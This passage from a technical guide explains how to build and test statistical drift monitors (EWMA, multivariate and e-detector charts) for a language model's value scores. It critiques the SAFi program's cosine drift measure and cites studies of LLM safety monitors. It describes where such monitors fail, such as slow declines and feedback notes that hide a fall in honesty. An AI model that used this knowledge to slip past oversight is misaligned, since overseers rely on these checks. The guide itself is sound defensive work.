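The next table, from Lucas and Saccucci, compares charts that all average 500 points before a false alarm. The chart in the first row uses no smoothing. The table's three shifts correspond to lasting falls of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 in the honesty series.

| λ | L | Delay for 0.5 SD | Delay for 1 SD | Delay for 2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.090 | 201 | 54.6 | 7.26 |
| 0.40 | 3.054 | 71.2 | 14.3 | 3.52 |
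| 0.20 | 2.962 | 41.8 | 10.5 | 3.74 |
| 0.10 | 2.814 | 31.3 | 10.3 | 4.36 |
| 0.05 | 2.615 | 28.8 | 11.4 | 5.23 |
| 0.03 | 2.437 | 29.3 | 12.6 | 5.99 |

A small smoothing weight suits small lasting shifts because it reduces noise. After honesty falls by 0.01, the EWMA's expected value eventually settles 0.01 below the baseline whatever λ is. Without smoothing, that drop is half a standard deviation and the limit is 3.09 standard deviations below the baseline, so only an unusually low batch can raise the alarm. With λ = 0.05, the EWMA's standard deviation is 0.16 times that of a batch, so the same drop is 3.1 standard deviations of the EWMA. The limit is only 2.6 of these below the baseline, so the EWMA will eventually cross it even without an unusually low batch. Still smaller weights reduce the noise further, but they also slow the EWMA enough to cancel the benefit, which is why λ = 0.03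 does slightly worse than 0.05.

For a large shift, the delay from smoothing matters more than the noise it removes. After a fall of four standard deviations, a chart without smoothing takes 1.2 batches on average to detect the change, one with λ = 0.1 takes 2.2 and one with λ = 0.03 takes 3.1. A small λ is still usually the better choice because, at four batches a day, smoothing with λ = 0.1 delays detection of a fall this large by about six hours but detects a shift of half a standard deviation about six weeks sooner.

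Lucas and Saccucci observe that λ values between 0.25 and 0.50, which earlier writers often recommended, suit shifts of two standard deviations. For a shift of one standard deviation and a run of 500, the best range is 0.12 to 0.15, though any λ from 0.05 to 0.20 gives a delay within about one batch of the minimum. They disagree with Hunter's proposal to choose the λ that best forecasts past data, and prefer to design for shifts that may come. Their approach suits a value monitor better, because a good warm-up contains no drift to learn from.

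The rule that checks each batch against a limit of three standard deviations is slow to detect small shifts. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, it takes an average of 43.9 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation, or 11 days at four batches a day. An EWMA chart with λ = 0.4 and L = 2.9589 takes 12.7 observations, or about three days, with the same average of 370 observations between false alarms. It is also slightly quicker to detect a shift of three standard deviations, taking 1.95 observations on average instead of 2.00. The chapter warns against adding pattern rules to make the single-batch rule more sensitive, because they make false alarms far more frequent.

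The operator could instead use more probes per batch, which makes the same fall larger relative to the noise. But part of the noise in value scores is probably common to a whole batch, as in the chemical processes Lucas and Saccucci describe, and more probes don't reduce it. They note that if larger samples reduced all of the noise, there would be little need for smoothing. Even with 3,200 probes per batch instead of 200, a fall of 0.02 in honesty is a shift of slightly less than two standard deviations. The best possible delay drops from about ten batches to between three and four, but detection then takes more than 11,000 responses on average instead of about 2,000.

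### When the EWMA starts on the wrong side

Inertia lengthens these delays if the EWMA is near the opposite limit when the model changes. Lucas and Saccucci calculated this worst case for a chart with λ = 0.133 and L = 2.856. The average delay rises from 9.8 to 13.3 batches for a shift of one standard deviation, and from 2.6 to 4.2 for a shift of three. The extra wait is short in both cases, but it increases the delay for the larger shift by about 60%.

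Adding limits for single batches removes most of this risk. The program then raises an alarm if either the EWMA or the latest batch is out of range. Lucas and Saccucci suggest setting these limits at 4.0 to 4.5 standard deviations when the false-alarm run is 500. For the honesty score, four standard deviations means an alarm for any batch below 0.72 or above 0.88. Normally distributed scores would cross these limits about once in 15,800 batches, so the limits add few false alarms.

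A judge that sometimes fails would cause false alarms under these limits. For processes with occasional outliers, Lucas and Saccucci tested a different rule, which leaves a single batch beyond four standard deviations out of the EWMA and raises an alarm only after two such batches in a row. They advise against using it routinely because outliers are themselves a sign of a problem that needs fixing. In a value monitor, the rule could also miss a real fault in the model that lasted an hour and produced only one terrible batch.

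### Errors in the baseline

The table also assumes that the operator knows the true mean and standard deviation. An error in the baseline mean has the same effect as a shift of the same size in the true mean, so we can use the figures for small shifts to estimate how often it causes false alarms. After a warm-up of 16 batches, the estimated mean is typically wrong by 0.25 standard deviations. For a shift of that size, Lucas and Saccucci give an average of 106 batches to an alarm with λ = 0.1, so false alarms would come almost five times as often as intended. The average would be 374 batches without smoothing and 77 with λ = 0.03, because a smaller λ makes the detector more sensitive to small shifts and therefore to errors in the baseline.

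With 100 warm-up batches and λ = 0.1, a typical error in the estimated mean alone shortens the average run before a false alarm from 500 batches to roughly 300. An estimated standard deviation that is 7% too small, also a typical error, shortens it by about as much. Together, the two errors shorten it to about 200. If the estimated standard deviation is 7% too large, the average run rises to nearly 900, but real changes take longer to detect.

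*Performance Analysis of Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts When Parameters Are Estimated* (Jones, Champ and Rigdon, 2001) derives the distribution of run lengths for such charts and finds that estimating the parameters can make false alarms substantially more frequent and yet reduce sensitivity to real changes. Both can happen on one chart because an error in the baseline mean puts one limit too close to the true mean and the other too far from it.

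Two operators with the same model, probes and settings can have very different false-alarm rates because their warm-ups differed by chance. Saleh, Mahmoud and colleagues therefore treat the average run length itself as a random variable in *Another Look at the EWMA Control Chart with Estimated Parameters*. Averaging over all operators can hide this variation, as it did in Quesenberry's simulations.

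A longer warm-up helps, but it takes months to make a large difference. Jones developed design procedures that account for the use of estimates from the start. Saleh and colleagues use the bootstrap, which simulates new samples from existing data. In the same way, an operator can simulate many warm-ups from the estimated baseline, build a chart from each, and widen the limits until, say, 90% of the charts reach the intended run.

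A cruder method is to aim for a much longer average run before a false alarm than necessary. With λ = 0.1 and L = 3.283, that run is 2,000 batches in theory. If the mean and standard deviation have the errors described above, both in the harmful direction, it is still a little over 500. Detecting a shift of one standard deviation takes about three batches longer, which seems acceptable.

### Correlated batches

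Correlation between neighbouring batches makes the limits too narrow. If λ = 0.1 and batches k apart have correlation r^k, the EWMA's standard deviation grows by a factor of √((1 + 0.9r) / (1 − 0.9r)). For r = 0.3 this factor is √(1.27 / 0.73) = 1.32, so L = 2.814 is effectively only 2.13. The average run to a false alarm then drops from 500 batches to roughly 100, which the operator sees as about one false alarm a month instead of three a year.

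Widening the limits by the same 32%, to L = 3.71, brings the average run length back to roughly 500. For the honesty series, the limits move from 0.787 and 0.813 to 0.783 and 0.817.

Louw and colleagues describe a common alternative, fitting a time-series model and charting its prediction errors. The simplest version predicts that the next batch will keep 30% of the last batch's deviation from the baseline. If the baseline is 0.80 and the last batch scored 0.77, the prediction is 0.80 − 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.791, and a new score of 0.78 gives an error of −0.011. These errors are approximately uncorrelated, so the ordinary table applies to them.

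Neither remedy recovers the lost information. After a lasting fall of 0.02, the prediction soon drops by 0.006, so the average error is only −0.014. That is about 0.73 of the errors' standard deviation, and for a shift of 0.75 standard deviations Lucas and Saccucci give a delay of 15.9 batches. The operator should expect to wait about 16 batches instead of ten with prediction, and about as long with wider limits. A badly chosen prediction model can also cause excess false alarms, as Louw and colleagues found with a related chart.

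### Rare yes-or-no outcomes

Some values are easier to judge as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a reply contains dangerous medical advice. If the answer is almost always no, the scores are far from normally distributed. Suppose that 1% of replies are bad and the program updates an EWMA after every reply, with λ = 0.2. The EWMA's standard deviation is 0.033, but one bad reply raises the EWMA from about 0.01 to 0.21. That is a jump of six standard deviations, so with L = 3 every bad reply would raise an alarm.

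Ross and colleagues designed a detector for yes-or-no outcomes. It monitors a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, by recording 1 for each wrong classification and 0 for each correct one. It compares an EWMA of these outcomes with the average of all outcomes so far, and looks only for increases in the error rate. The right L depends on the error rate, which the program has to estimate as it goes, and running a new simulation after every item would take too long. Ross and colleagues ran the simulations in advance for many error rates and fitted a polynomial to the results, so the program can calculate L from the current estimate almost instantly. Khan and Sadaoui's *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) reviews 15 detectors, including this one.

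The approach is sound, but the published polynomials aren't safe to copy. At an error rate of 10%, the polynomial for one false alarm per 100 items gives L = 2.15, and the one for one per 1,000 gives L = 1.91. Rarer false alarms need a wider limit, so the polynomial for 1,000 must contain a mistake, probably a misprint. The polynomial for one false alarm per 400 items fails at low error rates. At 1% it gives L = 3.90, which puts the limit at 0.14. A single error always lifts the EWMA to at least 0.2, so the detector would raise a false alarm about once in 100 items.

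With a frozen baseline, the operator doesn't need a polynomial, because they have to simulate the limits only once. Batching the replies also helps. With 200 replies per batch and λ = 0.1, the EWMA is about as steady as an average of 3,800 replies. If 1% of replies are bad, those 3,800 would include about 38 bad ones, enough for the ordinary limits to be roughly right. If only one in 2,000 is bad, they would include about two, and the operator should replace the normal draws in the simulation with random counts of bad replies.

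When events are rarer still, nearly every batch contains none. *Properties of the exponential EWMA chart with parameter estimation* describes an alternative, an EWMA of the time between events. If dangerous replies used to come 5,000 replies apart on average and the smoothed gap shrinks to 2,000, the rate has more than doubled. But the baseline average is itself an estimate, and one based on 20 events would typically be wrong by more than a fifth.

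### A design procedure

The operator can set up the honesty chart in six steps.

1. Choose the average run to a false alarm from the number of investigations the staff can afford. Three a year means about 500 batches.
2. Divide the smallest change that matters by the standard deviation of a batch. A fall of 0.02 is one standard deviation.
3. Raise the target run to allow for errors in the baseline, then look up λ and L. For a run of 2,000 and a shift of one standard deviation, λ = 0.1 and L = 3.283 are a good pair. The limits are 0.785 and 0.815, and the expected delay is about 13 batches, or just over three days.
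4. Calculate the correlation between successive warm-up batches. With 100 batches, anything below about 0.2 could be chance. If it is clearly higher, chart the prediction errors or widen the limits.
5. Simulate the whole design, including the warm-up, first with no change and then with falls of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. If the delay is too long, run more batches, add probes or accept more false alarms.
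6. If a sudden collapse would do serious harm, add limits for single batches at four standard deviations or slightly more.

The operator should record these choices before monitoring starts, because it is tempting to widen the limits after an inconvenient alarm.

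## Watching several values at once

The six steps above set up a chart for honesty alone. A profile contains several values, and every extra chart is another source of false alarms. The operator can keep a chart for each value and widen the limits, or combine the values into one number that accounts for how they normally vary together. A simpler way to get one number is to measure how similar the newest profile is to past ones, as the open-source program SAFi does.

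### One chart for each value

Suppose the operator runs four charts on independent series, and each chart averages 500 batches before a false alarm. On any batch, each chart has about a 1 in 500 chance of starting a false alarm, so the chance that at least one does is about 4 in 500. The first false alarm therefore comes after about 125 batches on average, or one month instead of four.

Each chart needs a run of about 2,000 to restore a joint run of 500. But the design procedure already used a run of 2,000 to allow for errors in the baseline, so allowing for both baseline errors and multiple charts requires about 8,000 per chart. With λ = 0.1, L is then about 3.7, and a shift of one standard deviation takes 16 or 17 batches to detect, or about four days.

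Value scores are rarely independent. A reply that flatters a user's business plan may lose points for both honesty and respect for autonomy. Correlation makes false alarms on different charts coincide more often, so the joint run is between 125 and 500 batches. For normally distributed scores, correlation in either direction can only lengthen the joint run, so a run of 2,000 batches per chart is a safe choice. The lengthening is often small. If two values have a correlation of 0.8 and one EWMA is exactly at its limit of 2.814 standard deviations, the other is beyond its own limit on the same side only about 17% of the time.

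Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove a similar rule for dependent series. In place of an EWMA, each series has an e-detector, which is a running measure of evidence. If nothing has changed, the expected value of each e-detector when monitoring stops must be at most the expected number of batches observed, even when the decision to stop depends on all the series. Some CUSUM charts meet this condition. With four values and a target run of 500 batches, the program reports any value whose e-detector reaches 2,000 (4 × 500). At the first false alarm, the four e-detectors add up to at least 2,000. Their expected sum is at most four times the expected number of batches, so the expected wait for a false alarm is at least 500 batches.

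A variant lowers the threshold when several values show evidence of drift at once. The threshold is still 2,000 for one value alone, but it falls to 1,000 each for two values and 500 each for all four. This would work better for detecting a general decline in the model than deciding on each value separately.

Most alarms can be false even when the average time to a false alarm is long. As Dandapanthula and Ramdas point out, if nothing has changed, every value named in the first alarm is a false report, even if that alarm takes 10,000 observations on average. The share of genuine alarms also depends on how often the model changes. If an operator gets three false alarms a year and one alarm for a real change, three in four alarms are false.

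The operator can instead limit the expected number of false reports over a fixed monitoring period. Suppose the operator plans to watch a new release for 250 batches, about two months, and accepts 0.1 false reports on average. The threshold for each of the four e-detectors is then 4 × 250 / 0.1 = 10,000.

When each value has its own chart, an alarm shows which value changed and in which direction, such as a fall in honesty, so the investigator has somewhere to start. But separate charts don't account for the relationships between values. If honesty and autonomy usually rise and fall together, a small fall in one and a small rise in the other may be very unusual, even though neither crosses a limit.

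### One distance for the whole profile

Lowry, Woodall and colleagues (1992), in *A Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart*, extended the EWMA to several measurements at once. The smoothing formula stays the same, but xₜ now stands for the list of four batch averages and Eₜ for the list of four smoothed averages. The program then calculates one number, the squared distance of the smoothed profile from the baseline:

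T² = (Eₜ − μ)′ Σ_E⁻¹ (Eₜ − μ)

Here μ is the list of baseline means. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table with the variance of each value on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. In the long run, smoothing multiplies every entry by the same factor as before, so Σ_E = Σ × λ/(2 − λ). The program raises an alarm when T² exceeds a threshold h.

If the values are uncorrelated, T² is the sum of their squared z-scores. With two correlated values, whose z-scores are z₁ and z₂ and whose correlation is ρ, it is:

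T² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

The same formula gives the squared distance of a shift in the true means, measured in standard deviations of a batch. Suppose honesty and autonomy have a correlation of 0.8. If honesty falls by one standard deviation and autonomy rises by one, the squared distance is (1 + 1.6 + 1) / 0.36 = 10. If both fall by one, it is (1 − 1.6 + 1) / 0.36 = 1.1. The joint fall counts as a much smaller shift on the chart because the two values often fall together anyway.

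According to Lowry and colleagues, how quickly the chart detects a shift depends only on this distance. R Documentation's *Compute ARLs of MEWMA control charts*, a manual page for Knoth's software package, lists average delays for a chart tracking four values with λ = 0.1, h = 12.73 and a false alarm about once in 200 batches. The average delay is 12.2 batches for a distance of 1, 7.2 for 1.5, 5.2 for 2 and 3.4 for 3. These figures give estimated delays for honesty and autonomy if the other two values don't change and are unrelated to those two.

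| Change, in standard deviations | Squared distance | Distance | Approximate delay in batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both values fall by 1 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 11 to 12 |
| Honesty falls by 1, autonomy stays the same | 2.8 | 1.67 | 6 to 7 |
| Honesty falls by 1, autonomy rises by 1 | 10 | 3.16 | 3 to 4 |

For four separate charts to average 200 batches between false alarms jointly, each would need to average 800. Lucas and Saccucci's results imply that any one of these charts would take about 11 batches to detect a shift of one standard deviation. The multivariate chart is therefore much quicker than separate charts when the usual relationship between two values breaks down, but no quicker when both values fall together.

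It also does well when many uncorrelated values change slightly. If all four fall by half a standard deviation, the squared distance is 4 × 0.25 = 1, so the delay is again about 12 batches. Any single chart would take more than 30 on average, though the first of the four alarms would come sooner.

The advantage can disappear when a profile has many values and only one of them changes. For 20 uncorrelated values, the manual page gives a delay of 20.2 batches to detect a shift of distance 1, with a false alarm about once in 200 batches. To match that false alarm rate, 20 separate charts would each have to average 4,000 batches between false alarms. They would still detect a shift of one standard deviation in a single value, which is also a distance of 1, after about 15 batches. The multivariate chart is slower because the noise from the other 19 values also enters T².

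The chart does not distinguish improvement from decline. A rise in all four values gives the same T² as an equal fall, so the program should always report the smoothed scores with the alarm.

### Setting the threshold

*The Steady-State Behavior of Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* (Knoth, 2018) gives thresholds for λ = 0.1 and a run of 200 batches: 8.63 for two values, 10.78 for three, 12.72 for four and 22.66 for ten. The threshold rises with the number of values because T² includes noise from each one. For a stable model with four values, the long-run average of T² is 4.

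Longer runs and lighter smoothing both need higher thresholds. Knoth's *Compute alarm threshold of MEWMA control charts* gives a threshold of 16.38 for four values, λ = 0.25 and a run of 500. The same software can calculate the threshold for λ = 0.1, which is probably near 15. *Designing a Multivariate EWMA Control Chart* (1997) has further recommendations for choosing the settings.

These calculations assume independent batches. *Covariate-Dependent Functional Principal Component Analysis for SHM* (2026), a paper on structural health monitoring, avoids this assumption by simulating new series from randomly chosen blocks of consecutive daily scores from the warm-up. Joining these blocks keeps most of the correlation between neighbouring days. The paper estimates the average run for each candidate threshold from 100,000 simulated series and picks the threshold that gives the desired average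 run.

An operator could use the same method for four separate charts. Each block contains the scores for all four values, so the simulation preserves the correlation between them and would show whether the joint run is closer to 125 or to 500. But blocks drawn from a short warm-up repeat the same few weeks of data, so the simulation cannot include rare events that did not happen in those weeks.

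Inertia affects this chart too. The delays in the table assume that the smoothed profile was at the baseline when the model changed, which Knoth calls potentially misleading. Lowry and colleagues recommend always adding a Hotelling chart to guard against inertia. This chart applies the squared-distance test to each batch without smoothing. For four values, a single-batch threshold of 23.5 would give a false alarm about once in 10,000 batches, so adding the chart would hardly change the joint false-alarm rate.

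### Running covariances and how much data they need

Welford's method needs only one addition to supply the covariances. For each pair of values x and y, the program keeps a running sum of products, C:

Cₙ = Cₙ₋₁ + (xₙ − old mean of x)(yₙ − new mean of y)

The covariance is Cₙ / (n − 1).

For example, the five honesty scores used earlier were 0.80, 0.84, 0.78, 0.82 and 0.76. Suppose the autonomy scores for the same batches were 0.72, 0.72, 0.64, 0.68 and 0.64. After four batches, C is 0.0020. The fifth honesty score is 0.05 below the old honesty mean of 0.81, and the fifth autonomy score is 0.04 below the new autonomy mean of 0.68. Their product is 0.0020, so C becomes 0.0040 and the covariance is 0.0040 / 4 = 0.0010. Dividing by the product of the standard deviations, 0.0316 and 0.04, gives a correlation of 0.79.

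A monitor for four values stores one shared count, four means, four sums of squares and six sums of products, which makes 15 numbers. In a language that can handle lists and matrices, the program is hardly longer than the one for a single value:

```
# Warm-up: x and m are lists, C is a matrix
n = 0; m = 0; C = 0
for each warm-up batch x:
    n = n + 1
    d = x - m
    m = m + d / n
    C = C + outer_product(d, x - m)

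# Freeze the baseline
centre = m
SigmaE = C / (n - 1) * lambda / (2 - lambda)

# Monitoring
E = centre
for each new batch x:
    E = lambda * x + (1 - lambda) * E
    D = E - centre
    T2 = transpose(D) * inverse(SigmaE) * D
    if T2 > h: report T2 and the z-score of each value
```

T² is easy to calculate, but estimating the covariances takes more data than estimating the means. The covariance matrix has ten distinct entries for four values and 210 for 20. T² uses the inverse of this matrix, which magnifies estimation errors when values are strongly correlated. After the four-week warm-up of 112 batches, an estimated correlation of 0.8 is typically off by about 0.03. When honesty falls and autonomy rises, an error of that size changes the squared distance from 10 to about 8.7 if the correlation is underestimated, or 11.8 if it is overestimated.

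Estimating the covariance matrix also makes T² too large on average. If batches are independent and normally distributed, a baseline of 112 batches inflates T² by about 5% with four values and 23% with 20 values. A baseline of 20 batches inflates it by 36% with four values. If there are no more batches than values, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so T² can't be computed. Errors in the estimated means inflate T² further, especially when λ is small, as they do in a chart of a single value.

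*Properties of the T2 Control Chart When Parameters Are Estimated* (Champ, Jones-Farmer and Rigdon, 2005) recommends sample sizes for the unsmoothed chart and gives corrected limits for when large samples are unavailable. *Properties of Multivariate Control Chart with Estimated Parameters* (2007) analyses the smoothed chart as well. For some smoothed designs, a sufficient warm-up could take thousands of batches, or years at four batches a day. Most operators would do better to widen the threshold than to wait that long. They can work out how much to widen it by simulating the whole design, including the warm-up, as they would for one value.

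### Finding the value behind an alarm

T² doesn't show which value caused an alarm. The operator can investigate by removing one value at a time and recalculating T². If T² barely changes, the removed value added little beyond what the others already showed.

For example, a chart might track honesty and autonomy, with a threshold of 8.63 and a correlation of 0.8 between the two scores. The smoothed honesty score is 3.5 of its standard deviations below the baseline, and the smoothed autonomy score is 2.8 below. T² is 12.25, so the program raises an alarm. T² stays at 12.25 when autonomy is left out but drops to 7.84 when honesty is left out. Autonomy has fallen exactly as far as expected given the fall in honesty, so the operator should start with honesty.

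In another alarm, honesty is 2 standard deviations below the baseline and autonomy is 1.5 above. T² is 30.7, but it would be only 4 with honesty alone and 2.25 with autonomy alone. Neither value explains the alarm by itself. It occurred because the two scores, which usually move together, moved in opposite directions. The investigator should read replies that score low on honesty and high on autonomy. Perhaps the model now leaves more decisions to users but tells them less about the risks.

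Identifying which value changed can be inconclusive, especially with many values. Dandapanthula and Ramdas note that controlling false reports about which series changed can require more evidence than raising an alarm that something changed. An operator may therefore know that the profile has moved but need several more days to tell which value changed.

For a profile of four values, separate charts seem the best default, since they need less data and their alarms are easier to interpret. A multivariate chart is worth adding if the warm-up is long and some values are strongly correlated. Both methods then contribute false alarms, so each must be set to raise fewer. To keep the combined average at about one false alarm every 500 batches, the operator could set the multivariate chart to average one every 1,000 batches and each of the four separate charts one every 4,000.

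### SAFi and the cosine measure

SAFi, an open-source program by Nelson Amaya, supervises a language model while it talks to users. It comes closer than most software to monitoring a value profile. *SAFi*, the paper that introduces the program, describes four modules. One model drafts a reply, and a second approves or rejects it. After the user receives an approved reply, a third model scores it on each of the chosen values. The fourth module, Spirit, only does arithmetic on the scores, without a language model.

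In the paper, each score is −1, 0 or 1. Amaya's *The Five Faculties* describes a later version with a continuous scale from −1 to 1. Each value also has a weight. In the paper's financial adviser example, the client's best interest has a weight of 0.4, and prudence, transparency and objectivity have weights of 0.2 each. Multiplying each score by its value's weight gives the reply's profile, pₜ. The program uses an EWMA to smooth the profiles into a memory, μₜ.

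Amaya, in *I Built a Feedback Loop That Coaches LLMs at Runtime Using NumPy*, gives the previous memory a default weight of β = 0.9, so λ = 0.1. The drift of each new reply is one minus the cosine of the angle between its profile and the previous memory:

drift = 1 − (pₜ · μₜ₋₁) / (|pₜ| |μₜ₋₁|)

The dot means multiplying the two lists value by value and adding the results. The bars mean a list's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Drift is 0 when the two profiles have the same proportions and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

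The cosine ignores the overall size of the scores, which is a serious weakness in a drift monitor. Suppose the memory holds 0.8 for each of four equally weighted values, and a new reply scores 0.4 on all of them. The drift is zero because the proportions are the same, even though every score has halved. If only one score halves, the cosine is 3.5 / (2 × 1.803) = 0.971, so the drift is only about 0.03.

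The weights change these figures more than one might expect, because they affect both lists. With the financial adviser's weights and equal starting scores, halving the score for the client's best interest gives a drift of 0.055, while halving the score for prudence gives 0.017. The first drift is more than three times the second, although the first weight is only twice the second.

The result also depends on where zero falls on the scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 in all four values again gives no drift. If the operator converts the same scores to a scale from −1 to 1, they fall from 0.6 to −0.2 and the drift is 2, the maximum possible. A z-score would be the same on either scale. If a reply scores 0 on every value, its profile has no direction, and SAFi returns no drift figure.

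The cosine has no variance term, so it doesn't give a false-alarm rate. A drift of 0.03 might be routine for a value whose scores vary a lot but very unusual for one whose scores barely change. Amaya explains that a drift near 0 means consistent behaviour and a drift near 1 means a significant change, but gives no alarm threshold. With equal weights and an evenly balanced memory, a reply with no negative scores can't produce a drift above 0.5, however uneven its scores are.

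An operator could set a threshold by recording the drift of many replies while the model is stable and simulating the false alarm rate. Without this step, a threshold is hard to interpret. For comparison, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, combine four measures of change in a system that repeatedly revises its own answers, and set a threshold of 0.44 using 18 tasks. Their index averaged 0.335 with a standard deviation of 0.12, so the threshold is less than one standard deviation above the mean. They don't report how often a system that hadn't drifted would cross it. The paper also gives the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5% and 91.5%, so its figures may be unreliable.

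SAFi compares the raw scores of a single reply with a memory that updates as scores change, which makes slow changes very hard to see. Suppose one of four equally weighted scores falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.4 over 400 replies. The memory lags by about ten replies, so it stays within about 0.01 of the latest score. Apart from noise, the drift stays below 0.0001 throughout. This contradicts the claim in *The Five Faculties* that the drift figure helps operators detect gradual erosion before it becomes critical. SAFi's AI marketing agent wrote that article, and a human editor reviewed it.

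The measure gives a signal about the balance between values after every reply. If the memory holds equal positive scores and a new reply scores 1 on three values and −1 on the fourth, the drift is 0.5, even though the reply's average score is still positive. That could help staff choose which replies to read. Calculating the drift takes little computation once the scores exist, though running the model that produces them still costs money. An operator who used the measure would also need a chart of each value's level.

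### SAFi's results and its feedback loop

The evidence for SAFi mostly concerns a different part of the program, the part that approves or blocks individual replies. In the paper's tests, SAFi made the expected decision on 197 of 200 prompts about finance and health, while the same underlying model with the rules in its system prompt passed 176. The paper leaves long-term tests of the memory and its feedback to future work.

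Amaya reports that the program maintained "97.9% long-term consistency" over 1,600 interactions and blocked 20 replies. He also describes one case in which the drift figure showed a weakness in a model's reasoning about justice before an opponent exploited it in a debate. Both claims come from Amaya, the program's developer, who reports no control group or count of missed changes. He also does not define consistency. If it is one minus the average drift, a model that became equally worse on every value could still score 100%.

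SAFi also changes the series it monitors. After scoring a reply, it writes a short note with the overall score, the drift and the weakest value, and adds the note to the model's instructions for the next reply. A low score for justice may therefore increase the emphasis on justice in the next reply. This feedback could help users, but it makes successive scores depend on each other, so run lengths calculated for independent scores no longer apply.

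Feedback can also hide a decline. If an update makes the model less honest and the notes partly correct it, the scores will fall less than the model's own honesty. An operator who uses such notes could run the probe set with and without them, keeping a separate baseline for each. The scores with notes would reflect what users receive, and comparing them with the scores without notes would show how much the product relies on the correction.

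## Testing a monitor, and how such monitors have performed

Amaya's figures for SAFi don't include how many changes the program missed. Ordinary monitoring can't measure this, because a missed change leaves no record. To find out, an operator has to introduce changes of known size and check whether the monitor reports them, preferably before anyone relies on its alarms.

### Replaying unchanged scores

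The operator first runs the finished program on recorded batches from a period when nothing changed and counts the alarms, all of which are false. The recording should come from after the warm-up, because the baseline fits the warm-up batches better than new ones. Real scores contain correlations, outliers and daily cycles that a simulation with normally distributed draws omits, so replaying them can reveal that the alarm limits are far too narrow.

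A replay can't confirm that false alarms are rare. Suppose the honesty chart raises no alarm in four weeks, or 112 batches. A chart that averaged one false alarm every 37 batches would still have about a 5% chance of staying silent that long. To rule out an average below 500 batches with the same confidence, the operator would need about 1,500 silent batches, or a year of data. A replay mostly catches gross errors, and the operator still has to estimate the false-alarm rate by simulation.

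### Adding changes of known size

Next, the operator simulates a sudden, lasting fall in honesty scores by subtracting 0.02 from every recorded honesty average after a chosen batch. The delay is the number of batches from that point to the alarm. The operator repeats the test from many starting points and with larger and smaller falls.

To simulate a gradual decline, the operator can subtract 0.0005 from the first batch, 0.001 from the second, and so on. With λ = 0.1 and L = 3.283, the expected EWMA crosses its lower limit at batch 39, almost ten days after the decline began, when honesty is already down by nearly 0.02. The same chart takes about 13 batches to detect a sudden fall of that size.

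The chart should run on unchanged batches before each artificial change. *Another look at synthetic-type control charts* (2021) studies charts that raise an alarm when two extreme points occur close together. Some of them begin with a head start, as if an extreme point had just occurred. These charts detected a change much faster from a fresh start than after a long run, and the paper warns that fresh-start figures alone are misleading. An EWMA chart with narrow early limits has a similar advantage at the start. When λ = 0.1, 50 unchanged batches are enough to remove this advantage, because they reduce the starting value's weight to 0.5%. An alarm during those batches counts as a false alarm, and the operator excludes that run when measuring detection delays.

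Changing the scores of individual replies is more realistic than changing batch averages. Lowering eight of the 200 honesty scores from 1 to 0.5 reduces the average by 0.02 and also changes the spread, as a real decline probably would.

### Altering the model on purpose

Changing recorded scores tests only the statistics. To find out whether the judge overlooks flattery or the probes are too easy, the operator has to run the whole process on an altered model.

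The easiest alteration is a system prompt that tells the model to encourage users and avoid criticism. This should lower honesty on questions like the one about the weak business plan. If readers can see the difference in the replies but the scores barely move, the problem is in the probes or the judge, and changing the threshold won't fix it. The operator should try mild and strong versions of the prompt, and a harmless edit, such as a new date format, to check that the monitor doesn't react to every edit.

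Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, show that a monitor's performance can depend greatly on the scores it uses. Their monitor checked single answers and conversations as models produced them, and raised an alarm when a verifier's score fell below a fixed threshold. This is a different task from detecting drift. The monitor flagged nearly all harmful outputs when it used a verifier trained for the dataset. When it used Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, it flagged fewer than 80% of the successful attacks in a set of conversations where testers tried to provoke harmful replies.

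The gap was wider for mathematics, where a separate verifier caught more than 90% of wrong solutions at a false-alarm level of about 30%, while the model's own word probabilities caught about half. The choice of statistical method mattered less, since the fixed threshold was competitive with more elaborate sequential tests that used the same scores.

### Reporting the results

Suppose the operator makes 20 independent test changes, and the monitor reports 15 of them within a week. The detection rate is 75%, but with so few trials the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 89%. If many of the changes use the same recorded weeks, the trials overlap and the true uncertainty is larger.

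The operator should report the number of missed changes along with the whole distribution of delays, or at least the median and the longest. A single run, like the Behavioral AI simulation, gives only one delay, so it can't show the spread. Averaging over detected changes alone makes an insensitive monitor look faster than it is, because the average omits the changes that are hardest to detect. Schirmer and colleagues measure delay in this way. In their mathematics experiment, the elaborate tests caught more wrong answers than the fixed threshold but caught them later, and some of that extra delay may come from hard cases that the threshold missed.

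The operator must choose λ and L before looking at any test changes. If someone lowers L until the monitor catches all 20, that result is weak evidence that the monitor will catch the next one. After any such adjustment, the operator needs to test the monitor on new changes.

### A test on 100-turn dialogues

Ali Şenol's *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* tested several drift detectors, including an EWMA, in a setup with many of these features. Şenol built 100-turn dialogues in which a model must track something that changes, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. Every turn reports new events and asks a question, and a separate program calculates the right answer. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each went through 30 dialogues. The difficulty of the questions stayed constant in 12 dialogues and changed at scheduled turns in the other 18, for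 example from easy to hard at turn 51.

Şenol scored the replies on six measures, including accuracy, coherence (whether consecutive steps of the reasoning contradict each other) and stability (how similar repeated replies to the same question are). The detectors were an EWMA, a CUSUM, Page-Hinkley, and two machine-learning methods, DDM and ADWIN. Their inputs were moving averages of the measures, usually over 20 turns. Şenol chose the threshold using only the stationary dialogues, taking the most sensitive one that raised an alarm in at most 5% of them. An alarm counted as a detection if it came within 33 turns of the change.

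The first results were poor, largely because the dialogues meant to be stationary weren't. When the models were given the whole conversation, they answered about 60% of questions correctly over the first five turns but only about 10% beyond turn 20, even when the questions didn't get harder. For accuracy, most configurations had no threshold that met the 5% target. On the other measures, the detectors caught at most 11% of the scheduled changes.

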